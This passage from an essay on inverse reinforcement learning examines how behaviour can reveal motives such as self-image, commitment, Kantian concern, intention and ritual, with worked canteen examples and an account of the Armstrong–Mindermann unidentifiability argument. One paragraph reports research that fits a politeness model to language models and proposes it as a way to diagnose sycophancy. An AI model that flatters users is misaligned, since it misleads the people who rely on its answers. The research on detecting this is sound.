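| 75 | 6.29 | – | – | – |

Without a donation, bigger discounts always sold more tickets. With a donation of 10 or 15 RMB, sales fell when the discount rose from 35 to 50 RMB. Both falls were modest, and the one with the 15 RMB donation would only just pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. Adding a donation to a large discount had a much clearer effect. At 60 RMB off, a 15 RMB donation that cost the buyer nothing cut sales from 6.0% to 1.4%. Someone who was merely indifferent to the charity would still have bought the ticket.

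The evidence suggests that customers did not take a generous promotion as a sign of a bad film. A discount of 75 RMB sold more tickets than any other offer, while a discount of 60 RMB with a donation of 15, worth the same in total, sold fewer than a quarter as many. Dubé and colleagues also telephoned some of the customers the next day and asked how far they agreed that buyers wanted to feel good about themselves by donating. For offers with a 15 RMB donation, average agreement fell from 9.85 to 5.41 on an 11-point scale as the discount rose from 35 to 60 RMB. However, each average came from only 27 people, and the sample included non-buyers, who had to guess at other people's motives.

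To estimate what the customers wanted, Dubé and colleagues gave them the utility function

U(buy) = V + g·a − s·p + λ₁E(g | buy) − λ₂E(s | buy) + error

Here V is the value of the film, a is the donation, p is the price, g is how much the customer cares about donations, and s is how much they mind paying. The two E terms are what the customer would conclude about their own g and s after buying at that price and donation. Not buying has its own image terms, which are what the customer would conclude from declining. The weight λ₁ is how much the customer wants to seem generous, and λ₂ is how much they want not to seem driven by price.

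What customers conclude about themselves from buying depends on what sort of person buys, which in turn depends on those conclusions. Because a given set of preferences may allow several equilibria, Dubé and colleagues treated the beliefs attached to each offer as extra unknowns instead of solving for equilibria separately for each set of preferences. Their estimator searches for the combination of preferences and beliefs that makes the recorded purchases most likely, accepting only beliefs that satisfy Bayes' theorem. Where the same preferences allow several equilibria, this picks the one that best fits the purchases. The method assumes that everyone who receives a given offer is in the same equilibrium, and that before choosing, customers know how tastes vary in the population but not which tastes are their own.

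The best-fitting version has two groups of customers. About 98.5% are not very sensitive to price, and the estimated value they place on a donation is too small to distinguish from zero. The other 1.5% like the film and the donation a great deal but are more than a hundred times as sensitive to price. Both image weights are positive and statistically significant, and adding them improves the fit by far more than chance would explain.

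These estimates show how a price cut can reduce sales. With a 15 RMB donation and a price of 70, 2.7% of customers buy, nearly all of them from the large group. At a price of 60, the small group starts buying, so a purchase now suggests that the buyer is a bargain hunter. The cheaper ticket adds 0.39 units of ordinary utility for the average customer, but the image gained by buying falls by 1.74 units. The large group almost stops buying, and total sales fall to 1.5% of customers.

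In the estimates, buying at the lower price is better evidence of generosity, because the small group likes donations. The others stay away because they don't want to seem driven by price, and a version of the model in which customers care only about seeming generous doesn't reproduce the fall in sales. This explanation differs somewhat from the one Dubé and colleagues give elsewhere in the study, where discounts undermine the buyer's belief in their own generosity.

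The published abstract of *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior* concludes that ego utility, not altruism, mainly drives the response to donations. The estimates are weights, not percentage shares of the response, and they leave room for some altruism. The best estimate for the large group is that people value 1 RMB for the charity about half as much as 1 RMB off the price, although the uncertainty range includes zero. The image weights also depend on the dips in sales and on the assumption of two distinct groups. When Dubé and colleagues assumed instead that tastes follow a bell curve, the model fit much worse.

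The problem of multiple equilibria returns when the fitted model is used for forecasting. At a price of 25.50 RMB with a donation of 16, the model allows purchase rates of 3.9%, 3.4% or 1.8%, and there is no purchase data to choose among them. Dubé and colleagues compared three rules, which select the most likely equilibrium, the best one for the seller and the best one for customers. The rules gave the same result for at least 98% of more than 27,000 combinations of price and donation. In the model, revenue is highest at a price of 36.25 RMB with a donation of 1, whereas without donations the best price is 20.50 RMB.

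### Habits, upbringing and conversation

A self-image may depend on a person's habits more than on any single act. Ordinary IRL can't represent this directly, because it gives an act in a given state the same reward however often the person does it. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) studies agents whose objective is a concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action. The paper doesn't discuss self-image, but a diner who wants to be someone who usually clears up fits its definition of such an agent.

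Suppose this diner returns a share f of trays, and the resulting self-image is worth 2.6f − f² per meal. The effort of returning them subtracts 2f, so the total is 0.6f − f², which is highest at f = 0.3. The diner therefore returns 30% of trays deliberately and without error. A fixed reward per returned tray can't properly explain this. If each return were worth more than 2 units, the diner should return every tray, and if it were worth less, none. At exactly 2 units, 30% would be no better than any other percentage.

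Çelikok and colleagues cite a proof that some concave objectives have no equivalent fixed reward. They add that ordinary IRL can exclude the true reward even with perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour. In their example, a captain likes port A best but sails to port B, because the route to A passes sharks and the captain is tired enough to make steering errors. Ordinary IRL excludes the captain's real preferences because a captain with those preferences who steered perfectly would go to A.

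Their solution treats one agent as a vast population of identical agents. In the diner's case, the value of returning a tray then depends on how often the population does it. A reward explains the behaviour if no single member could gain by acting differently while the rest do not change. At f = 0.3, one more return adds 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 units of image, which exactly offsets the effort. The inference becomes the kind of inverse game that Goktas and colleagues solve, with a single real player. But this covers only an image that depends on the diner's own record, and in the signalling model the image also depends on what an indifferent diner would have done.

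Upbringing could explain why people find some acts rewarding even when no one is watching. In *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), a simulated learner moves around a small grid. Each step lowers its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. If the caregiver leaves halfway through training, an ordinary learner soon stops going to the square. A second learner uses the caregiver's feedback to train a neural network that predicts the reward, then uses those predictions as its reward after the caregiver leaves. It keeps reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver stays.

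Behaviour can outlast its external rewards either through habit, as the error view describes, or because the learner has an internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation separates the two. Learners trained with one obstacle then faced five. The learner with the internal reward kept improving and did significantly better than a copy that repeated its old policy. In the canteen, an observer could test for the same difference by moving the rack. A diner acting out of habit will head for the old spot, while one with an internalised reward will look for the new one.

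Internalised rewards can also go wrong. With only a twelfth of the training data, the learner's internal reward rose while it visited the square less often, because it had found a loop to which its faulty network assigned a high reward. The model does not include self-image, since the learner holds no beliefs about what kind of agent it is. It shows only that a reward can come from other people and still guide behaviour when they are absent.

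Conversation is a case where researchers have put image into a model and fitted its weight to what people choose to say. The polite-speech model that Murthy and colleagues borrow, published by Yoon and colleagues in 2020, builds up in steps. A simple speaker balances informing a listener against pleasing them, with a weight φ on informing. A listener hears the words and infers both the speaker's real opinion and φ. A more sophisticated speaker anticipates this and chooses an utterance u according to

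U(u) = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × log P(φ | u)

The last term, self-presentation, is larger when the utterance makes the listener more confident that the speaker strikes the balance φ. Someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five might call it "not amazing", which is fairly informative and shows an effort to be kind.

In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, the fitted weight on self-presentation was 0.62 for people trying to be informative, 0.44 for those trying to be kind, and 0.54 for those trying to be both. The weights multiply quantities on different scales, so 0.62 doesn't mean that self-presentation accounts for 62% of the motive.

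Because the chain of reasoning stops after a few steps, the model gives one answer and needs no equilibrium. The same shortcut works for the trays. If diners imagine a judge who assumes that nobody cares about image, a self-image weight of 0.83 explains what they do in the empty room, close to the equilibrium value of 0.82.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to the choices that language models made among eight phrases in similar scenes. The language models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which newer ones have since replaced. Instructions to make someone feel good raised the weight on self-presentation, lowered the weight on information and shifted φ sharply towards kindness. These instructions changed the weights more than the corresponding goals did in people. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern could help diagnose sycophancy. They also followed two open models through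 training on preference data. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. The formula describes the outputs reasonably well, but it could do so whether or not a language model has anything like an image to protect.

### Is self-image only reputation?

Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, argues that when people seem to want a good self-image, they really want a good reputation. In everyday life, people's actions tend to have social consequences, and their psychology is well adapted to this. In an artificial experiment where nobody else will know what they did, they still behave the same way, which looks like self-signalling. If so, the diner on the night shift would be behaving in a way that is sensible around other people.

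The cinema offers are some evidence against this, because customers received them in ordinary life and responded in private. But Dubé and colleagues report that buyers bought an average of 1.7 tickets each, so many must have taken somebody along, and a companion might well ask what the tickets cost. Wolff's explanation also applies to completely private purchases, and to experiments that hide choices from everyone else, if people respond with instincts they formed in public.

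A better reply is that a motive's origin doesn't determine what the motive is now. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner acquired its reward entirely from a caregiver, yet it still pursues that reward after the caregiver has left permanently. If diners are like this, an observer who wants to predict behavior on the night shift needs to include a reward that applies even when no one is watching, though it would never have developed without witnesses.

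We should be able to tell the two accounts apart by how experience changes behavior, as we can with errors. Eating alone hundreds of times should weaken a misplaced social instinct, but not a desire for the self-image itself.

Memory provides another test, at least for Bénabou and Tirole's version of the theory, in which people act to invest in their self-image. If a diner is certain to forget the meal by morning, returning the tray can't improve their self-image the next day. If they still return it, investment in self-image is not the reason.

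## Fifth view: some acts are not chosen for their results

Sanctions and self-image both explain an act by something the person gets out of it. On the fifth view, people sometimes act instead because they think an act is right, have already decided on it, or regard it as simply how a thing is done. A diner who returns a tray, certain that they will forget doing so, may not expect to gain anything. An observer who assumes that every act is chosen for a rewarding result will in such cases credit the person with a desire they don't have.

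### Commitment

Amartya Sen made the classic case for this view in *Rational Fools* (1977), an essay attacking the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, read the essay as separating narrow self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment. Sen illustrates these two motives with an example about torture, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). Your concern is sympathy if hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse but think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

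Sympathy is easy to fit into the plain model. If a diner feels bad for the cleaner, an observer can add the cleaner's workload to the diner's reward. Commitment is harder because, in Sen's phrase, it "drives a wedge" between what people choose and how well off they are. In the empty room, a 30% return rate implies a motive worth 1.15 units for returning a tray, and either sympathy or commitment could produce that rate. Returning the tray spares a sympathetic diner 1.15 units of bad feeling. For a committed diner, the 1.15 units measure only the strength of a reason, and the effort of returning the tray leaves them 2 units worse off.

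A sympathetic diner and a committed diner might respond differently to something that makes it easy not to think about the cleaner, such as a screen that hides the tables after lunch. The sympathetic diner could then leave the tray without feeling bad. The committed diner has no bad feeling to avoid, and the screen doesn't make leaving the tray any more acceptable to them.

Sen proposed replacing the single preference ranking with a structure that includes "metarankings", which are rankings of preference rankings. A diner might rank lunches by comfort and also by fairness to the cleaner, and wish to be a person who acts on the second ranking. The diner's behaviour at one lunch reveals at most which ranking they acted on.

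*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* traces how Sen's idea developed and reads him as doubting that economists can represent behaviour as maximising an agent's utility at all. The philosopher Philip Pettit disputed the most radical version, in which people act on goals that are not their own. He argued that anyone who deliberately pursues a goal has made it their own. If Pettit is right, a reward function can still describe a committed person's choices, but it should not be read as a measure of that person's welfare.

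### The last apple

Sen later described, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a guest who faces a fruit bowl with one apple left and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. No single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" allows both choices, because adding a second apple shouldn't change which of the two ranks higher.

Allowing for random error doesn't help, because no single value for an apple fits both choices. Suppose the guest takes a lone apple 10% of the time. With β = 1, taking an apple is then worth 2.20 units less than taking nothing, since ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. When there are two apples, the Boltzmann formula makes each one ninth as likely to be chosen as nothing, so the guest should take an apple 18% of the time. If the guest takes one 80% of the time instead, taking an apple must be worth 0.69 units more than taking nothing.

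Some changes of menu are easier to explain because the chooser learns something from them. In another of Sen's examples, you accept an acquaintance's offer of tea, but if the offer is tea or cocaine, you go home, because you have learned something about your host. An observer can handle this within the plain model by giving you beliefs about the host and updating them. The second apple changes the meaning of taking an apple, because somebody else can now have one too, but the guest learns nothing comparable from it.

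Defenders of the plain model reply that the observer has described the outcomes too crudely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes, and the guest ranks the first below taking nothing and the second above it. With values of −2.20 for the first, 0.69 for the second and 0 for taking nothing, the ordinary formula predicts what the guest does with both bowls.

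If the observer can redescribe outcomes without limit, any pattern of choice can be made to fit the theory. Suppose a guest took apples only from bowls containing an even number. The observer could say that an apple from an even bowl is a different outcome from an apple from an odd one. The theory would then rule nothing out, just as a separate taste for each room fitted the trays without explaining them. The philosopher John Broome suggested treating outcomes as different only where it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, the observer can treat the last apple as a different outcome, but not an apple from an even bowl. However, the observer now needs a view of what is reasonable before learning what the guest cares about.

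A learner can at least fix its descriptions in advance and reuse them. From the figures above, the penalty for taking the last of something is 0.69 + 2.20, or about 2.9 units. If that describes the guest's manners, a similar penalty should apply to the last biscuit. If the guest happily takes it, the observer has only relabelled what happened with the apples.

Sen himself treated manners as a constraint. The guest first sets aside any option that manners forbid, then chooses among the rest by ordinary preference. If the bowl holds one apple, the guest can't take it, but if it holds two, the guest may take either. For each bowl, a constraint and a penalty therefore lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when the guest is so hungry that the benefit of eating outweighs the penalty, because no benefit outweighs a strict constraint.

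### What if everyone did that?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put one kind of commitment into a formula in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Their player asks partly what will happen and partly what would happen if the other player did the same. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against someone who plays y. The player chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

At κ = 0 the player is selfish. At κ = 1 the player ignores what the other person will actually do and picks the strategy that would be best if both used it, which is why Alger and Weibull call the concern Kantian. This player can value the same outcome differently depending on the strategy behind it, but an observer can still fit the model to behaviour by estimating κ.

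In the one-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 whatever κ is. Defecting against a cooperator yields 5, but if both players defect, each gets 1, so the value of defecting is 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ. The player cooperates if 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, or κ ≥ 1/2.

This inequality is the same as the one for a selfish player in the repeated game, with κ in place of the patience δ. An observer who watches two people cooperate for years can't tell whether they are moral or patient. Even a player who stops cooperating after being cheated may have a high κ, because two players who both follow the strategy "cooperate until the other defects" do just as well as two who cooperate unconditionally. A single anonymous encounter distinguishes the two explanations, since a patient but selfish player will defect in it.

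Alger and Weibull also showed that natural selection can favour a positive κ when people tend to interact with others who share their preferences, as relatives and neighbours often do. The value it favours matches the strength of that tendency.

For the trays, let M be the loss to each diner if everybody left their trays. The mess that other people actually make is the same whatever this diner does, so it cancels out, and with β = 1 the log odds of returning a tray are κM − 2. κM must be 3.39 in the full room and 1.15 in the empty room. One value of κ explains both if a full room of abandoned trays is about three times as unpleasant as the few left by people who eat alone, which is plausible.

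The model predicts that if most diners start leaving their trays, a diner with a high κ will keep returning trays at the same rate, because M depends on what *would* happen if everyone left a tray. A diner who fears sanctions should stop, since people who leave their own trays are unlikely to scold others for it.

### How strong is the concern?

van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated κ for 136 people in a laboratory at Tilburg University. Each person made choices in 18 two-player games: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six games of trust and six ultimatum games. They chose for both roles, knowing they were equally likely to get either, and predicted what others would do. Payment depended on their choices in one randomly selected game and the accuracy of their predictions in another.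 Players were anonymous and met at random, which left little room for reputation.

One of the trust games shows how choices can reveal κ. The first player can end the game with 30 points each, or hand control to the second. The second player can then share, which gives each of them R points, or keep 90 and leave the first with 10. Suppose someone would share but is sure the other player would not, and doesn't mind falling behind. As first player, this person expects to lose 20 points by handing over control. A selfish player with the same belief won't do it whatever R is, because they don't expect to receive R.

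A Kantian player also considers what would happen if the other player adopted the same strategy of handing over control and sharing. They would then gain R − 30 in either role. They hand over control if 2κ(R − 30) ≥ 20(1 − κ), which requires κ ≥ 1/3 when R is 50 and κ ≥ 1/5 when R is 70. A player with κ = 0.25 therefore hands over control when R is 70 but not when it is 50, even though they never expect to receive the larger payoff. The experimenters could recognise this response only because they had asked people what they expected.

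The statistical model also allowed for people disliking being ahead or behind, and treated the remaining variation as Boltzmann error. Van Leeuwen and Alger set aside 24 people whose estimates were extreme. For the other 112, the median κ was 0.10, and individual values ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. The estimate was also 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01, when they treated everyone as a single representative player. When they divided people into two or three types, every type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15, although the types differed considerably in how they felt about inequality.

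These figures assume that people are neutral about risk, but 83% made a risk-averse choice in a separate lottery. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed a standard form of risk aversion instead, the model fitted better and the representative κ doubled to 0.20. Allowing people to reward kind moves and punish unkind ones hardly changed κ. The evidence for some concern of this kind is therefore fairly strong, but the estimated size of that concern depends on the rest of the model.

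A κ of 0.10 or 0.20 is too small to make someone cooperate in the one-round prisoner's dilemma above, where the threshold is 1/2, but it would tip close decisions. A κ of 0.10 could explain the empty room on its own only if M were 11.5 units, nearly six times the effort of returning a tray, which is high for the unpleasantness of a few dirty tables.

A simple gift would not have revealed κ. In an earlier draft, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) consider a donor whose gift triples in value on its way to the recipient, where either person could have been the donor. A donor who puts weight b on the recipient's payoff and 1 − b on their own gives everything if b is above 1/4 and nothing otherwise. A Kantian donor gives everything if κ is above 1/3 and nothing otherwise, so a full gift is consistent with either motive. The lone diner who spares the cleaner some work is in much the same position, so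 the observer can't tell kindness from principle there either.

The formula also requires players who could swap roles, which the experimenters arranged with a random draw. Diners and cleaners never swap, so a modeller has to imagine a draw before asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The modeller must also decide what counts as "the same". "Leave trays", "leave trays when eating alone" and "leave trays when late for a meeting" would have very different results if everyone adopted them. Choosing the description after seeing the behaviour gives the observer as much freedom as redescribing the apples did.

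### Keeping to an intention

People also stick to plans that are no longer the best option. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied this with simple navigation games in which participants crossed a two-dimensional map towards either of two equally desirable destinations. An unexpected drift then knocked them off course and made the destination they had been heading for the worse choice. People tended to persist with that destination, whereas an artificial agent that maximised expected utility at each step recalculated regardless of its earlier plan.

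Their choices also differed from the agent's before anything went wrong. They avoided routes that would keep both destinations open, and they settled on a later destination before reaching the nearer one. An earlier conference version of the research also reports that people committed gradually as they moved.

Suppose each step takes 1 unit of effort, and a drift leaves someone who was heading for destination A five steps from A and three steps from B. With β = 1 and equal rewards, the plain model predicts that they will switch to B 88% of the time. If they instead press on to A 80% of the time, fitting the model gives A a reward 3.39 units higher than B's. But the same person set out for B just as often, and would have pressed on to B if the drift had favoured A.

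The observer can fix this by adding the person's current intention to the state, along with a penalty of 3.39 for abandoning it. The penalty applies to leaving whichever destination the person picked first, so it no longer distorts the estimate of what each destination is worth. To check this, the observer could place someone who has not yet formed an intention at the spot where the drift ended. That person should choose B 88% of the time.

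In the canteen, a diner may leave their tray if a long queue forms at the rack before they stand up, but may well wait if the queue forms when they are halfway across the room with the tray. An observer who sees only the second case will overestimate how much the diner cares about returning trays.

Philosophers have long argued that intentions are not just strong desires. One standard reason, given in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), is that the two have different standards of consistency. You can reasonably want to spend tonight both at the cinema and at home, but it is irrational to *intend* both if you know you can't do both.

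It is less clear that the experiment reveals a separate motive. Sticking with a plan saves the effort of making another one, and someone who dreads replanning would also avoid routes that might lead to it. A plain utility model with a penalty for thinking might therefore explain much of the behaviour. Self-image might also explain it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues propose in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* that people first learn to keep commitments to real partners, and later keep to their own plans for the benefit of an inner audience.

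### When the form is what matters

Ritual poses a different problem, because a learner may have to copy details that achieve nothing. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) imagine an AI system learning to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm unless they are in storage. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips. The men used nine of the arrows and shot most of their game with a shotgun.

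An IRL system used to find what makes an arrow fly would probably discard the warm storage and the smoked feathers as noise, but the Awá would not. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. His arrows may work well, but the others mock him and treat the arrows as a sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness".

*Tradition and Invention* (Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse, 2022) describes the two ways of watching such behaviour. In the instrumental stance, a learner assumes that each step serves some physical result, and feels free to drop or improve steps. In the ritual stance, the learner assumes that the steps follow a convention, does not expect a physical reason for them and copies them closely. People switch between these stances according to cues in the situation, and can take either one towards the same activity. A newcomer who sees diners carry their trays clockwise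 round the room might take the shortest way to the rack or follow the same route as the others.

Standard IRL is closer to the instrumental stance, especially if the designer has given it only features that describe results. In *Spontaneous goal inference without concrete external goals*, Schachner and Carey (2011) suggested that people can also see a movement as its own goal, and that this is part of how we understand dance, exercise and ritual. In three experiments reported in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* (2013), they varied whether an action looked intentional and whether it was an efficient way to reach some outside goal, while keeping the path of the movement the same. Observers concluded that the movement was the goal only when the action was both intentional and inefficient.

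By Bayes' theorem, a diner's clockwise walk is evidence that the walk itself matters to them only if they could have gone straight to the rack. Suppose walking clockwise takes 4 units more effort than the direct route. A diner who only wants to reach the rack then walks clockwise 1.8% of the time at β = 1, while a diner for whom the walk itself matters does so 90% of the time. If the observer starts with a 5% probability that the walk matters, seeing one diner walk clockwise raises it to 72%. If a row of tables blocks the direct route, everyone has to go round, and the probability stays at about 5%. A diner swept along by a crowd provides no evidence either, because their movement wasn't a choice.

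The same inference may explain why young children copy pointless steps even when they know the steps are inefficient. *The role of context in “overimitation”* argues that children, like adults, can interpret such steps as goals. Children might instead think the steps are physically necessary or that everyone ought to perform them. A child who misunderstands the mechanism should stop copying the steps once somebody explains it, whereas a child who thinks there is a rule might object when somebody else leaves a step out.

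Concluding that the movement is the goal doesn't explain why anyone would have that goal. The plain model can already represent it as a liking for the walk, which has the same weaknesses as a liking for returning trays. To predict when people will change the movement or give it up, the learner needs information about what it does for them or their group.

### Loyalty, symbols and silly rules

One theory treats ritual as a signal of loyalty that is too burdensome to fake. Suppose being trusted as a team member is worth 5 units, and a long Friday clearing-up ceremony is a burden of 3 units for people who like the team and 7 for people who don't. Only the loyal members will attend, so everyone can see who they are. If a helpful manager shortens the ceremony so that these burdens fall to 1 and 4, everybody will attend, and nobody can tell from attendance who is loyal. On this theory, the wasted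 time is useful because it reveals who is loyal, and a learner should infer that the people who attend want the group's trust, rather than that they like the ceremony.

The evidence is mixed. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler examined 83 American communes from the nineteenth century and found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members. Secular communes that demanded more did not last longer, although a signal of loyalty should have been just as useful to them. The theory also does not easily explain rituals that people perform alone.

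Robert Nozick offered an explanation that needs no audience. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he argued that an act can stand for something else and take on some of its value, which he called symbolic utility. He proposed judging an act A by a weighted sum:

value of A = w₁ × causal expected utility + w₂ × evidential expected utility + w₃ × symbolic utility

The first term covers the act's results, the second covers what the act is evidence for, as in self-signalling, and the third covers what it expresses. A diner who has known for thirty years that they are considerate learns nothing from returning one more tray, but returning it may still express being considerate.

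Symbolic utility also needn't shrink with the chance of success. If there is a 50% chance that staff will put the tray back on the table by mistake, the expected benefit to the cleaner halves, but the gesture may mean just as much. An observer can test for this difference. Without such tests, symbolic utility can explain any act, just as unlimited redescription can, because an observer can always say that a puzzling act stood for something. A disciplined learner would predict that the value carries over to other acts with the same meaning, such as wiping the table, and disappears if the meaning changes.

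The third explanation is about what pointless rules do for a group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "important" if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, and "silly" if it doesn't. They stress that silly rules may be deeply meaningful to the people who follow them. Returning trays might be silly in this sense if paid staff have to check every table anyway.

In their model, two members of a group meet, and one becomes a potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys or breaks one of the group's rules. Some bystanders always punish violations and others never do, and punishers give up c units of payoff to signal which kind they are. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 unit when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Members know all the rules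 and payoffs but not the share of punishers, which they learn by watching. They can leave the group for good at any time and get 0.

Leaving aside the burden of signaling, membership is worth having if more than half the bystanders are punishers. Silly rules let members check this without risking a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if signaling is no burden, members' loss from having to learn the share of punishers, instead of knowing it from the start, approaches zero as the share of interactions under silly rules approaches 100%.

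For example, suppose a nervous member expects 60% of bystanders to be punishers, but gives this belief only as much weight as two observations. One important interaction without a punisher lowers the estimate to 40%, which is low enough to make leaving attractive. Now suppose the member first sees nine interactions under silly rules, in which about 60% of bystanders are punishers. The same bad experience then lowers the estimate only to 55%.

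The researchers simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting, to see what happens when signaling reduces the sender's payoff. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules did harm. If each signal took away 0.02 units, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. This happened because a victim gains 0.2 units on average under an important rule, and if nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a punisher loses 0.2 units on signals for every important interaction.

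The results changed when members became unsure of each other for no good reason. When signalling was a small enough burden, about 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed nine in ten interactions still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. In another test, only 40% of members were punishers, so members lost more than they gained by belonging. Groups with many silly rules then broke up within a few time steps, while the others took longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster breakup as an advantage because members escaped sooner.

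The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. If colleagues scold people about trays but ignore theft from the office fridge, a newcomer who sees a scolding learns nothing about whether their lunch is safe. The model also keeps each member's type fixed and takes for granted that punishers are willing to punish.

It explains a benefit to the group, which may not be anybody's motive. Anderson (2000) draws this distinction in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, a review of theories of social norms. An evolutionary explanation can show why a norm spread without mentioning anything its followers see as binding. She argues that to understand the followers, we also need to know how the norm expresses their identities, relationships or shared values. For example, an Awá man who keeps his arrows warm probably isn't doing it to gather information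 about punishers.

Suppose the manager installs a conveyor belt beside every table, so nobody has to walk to the rack. A learner's prediction of what people will do would depend on which explanation it had adopted.

| Explanation | What the learner infers | Forecast after the belt arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The movement is the goal | Diners value the walk itself | They keep walking to the rack |
| Loyalty signal | Diners want the group's trust | They look for another costly way to show loyalty |
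| Symbolic utility | Diners value what the walk expresses | They use the belt if it can express the same thing |
| Silly rule | Diners expect punishers to enforce the rule | They use the belt, but become less sure that people enforce other rules |

Very little IRL research deals with ritual directly. The arrow-maker is a thought experiment, and the members of the simulated groups already know every rule. Even so, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two mistakes a learner could make by treating all enforced rules alike. It might expect rules about dress to vary as little from place to place as rules about dangerous driving, although silly rules can vary for no reason. And when it can't follow every rule, it might relax them all equally, even though people would much rather it broke the dress code.

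But if self-driving cars made up much of the traffic and always ignored silly rules, taking no part in enforcing them, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about those rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether this would make the important rules of the road less stable.

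## What behaviour can and cannot identify

All five views can account for diners who return 80% of trays in a full room and 30% in an empty one. With unlimited observations, an observer would know exactly how often diners return their trays in every situation that comes up. Whether that is enough to decide between the views depends on what the observer assumes about how people choose, and on how much the situations differ.

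### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

If the observer assumes nothing about how people choose, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed this by describing a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the person's policy π, and any pair with p(R) = π is compatible with it. The error view explains the trays with a reward for an easy lunch and a biased planner, while the other views mostly keep the planner sound and add something to the reward.

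Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. Their argument then has four steps:

1. For any reward at all, some planner ignores it and produces π anyway. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
2. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
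3. The negative of the true reward is about as simple as the true reward. If the observer flips the sign of every reward and pairs it with a planner that flips the signs back before choosing, the behaviour stays the same.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, so an observer who looks for simplicity will pass it over.

Three of the absurd pairs fit a diner who always returns the tray in a full room and never in an empty one. The diner may want nothing, with a planner that is just a list of what they do. They may get 1 unit of reward for doing exactly what they do and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Or they may lose 1 unit for doing exactly what they do and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward. A program for any of these pairs can get the policy by running the planner of the shortest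 compatible pair on its reward, then add a few lines, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest pair.

Choosing the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. A helper that settled on the negated reward would conclude that diners want to be scolded and keep avoiding it by mistake.

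The last step is a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify which acts are biased and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of the bias would have to include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values. They argue that π contains none of this information.

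The claim about simplicity is the weakest part of the argument. The absurd pairs are made from the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the simplest way to produce it. If human behaviour does come from something like the reasonable pair, that pair might be the simplest way to produce the policy, however complicated it is. It would then be simpler than the absurd pairs, and than its own negative, by the few lines of code that they add. But the choice of programming language can easily reverse such a small margin, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages.

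The same argument could also be made about physics, where a list of everything that ever happened competes with the real laws. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if general relativity and a rival theory make exactly the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. With preferences the choice does matter, because a helper acts on them. For example, "the diner wants an easy lunch but chooses badly" and "the diner wants to return the tray" may predict the same behaviour, but they call for opposite kinds of help.

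### What it takes to narrow the set

Two modest assumptions rule out the absurd pairs. The first is that people choose the better of two actions more often than the worse one. A diner who returns 80% of trays in the full room then can't be indifferent or aiming for the lowest reward, but they could still be aiming for the highest reward and getting it for doing exactly what they do. To exclude that pair, the observer also has to assume that rewards depend only on certain things, such as effort and clean tables.

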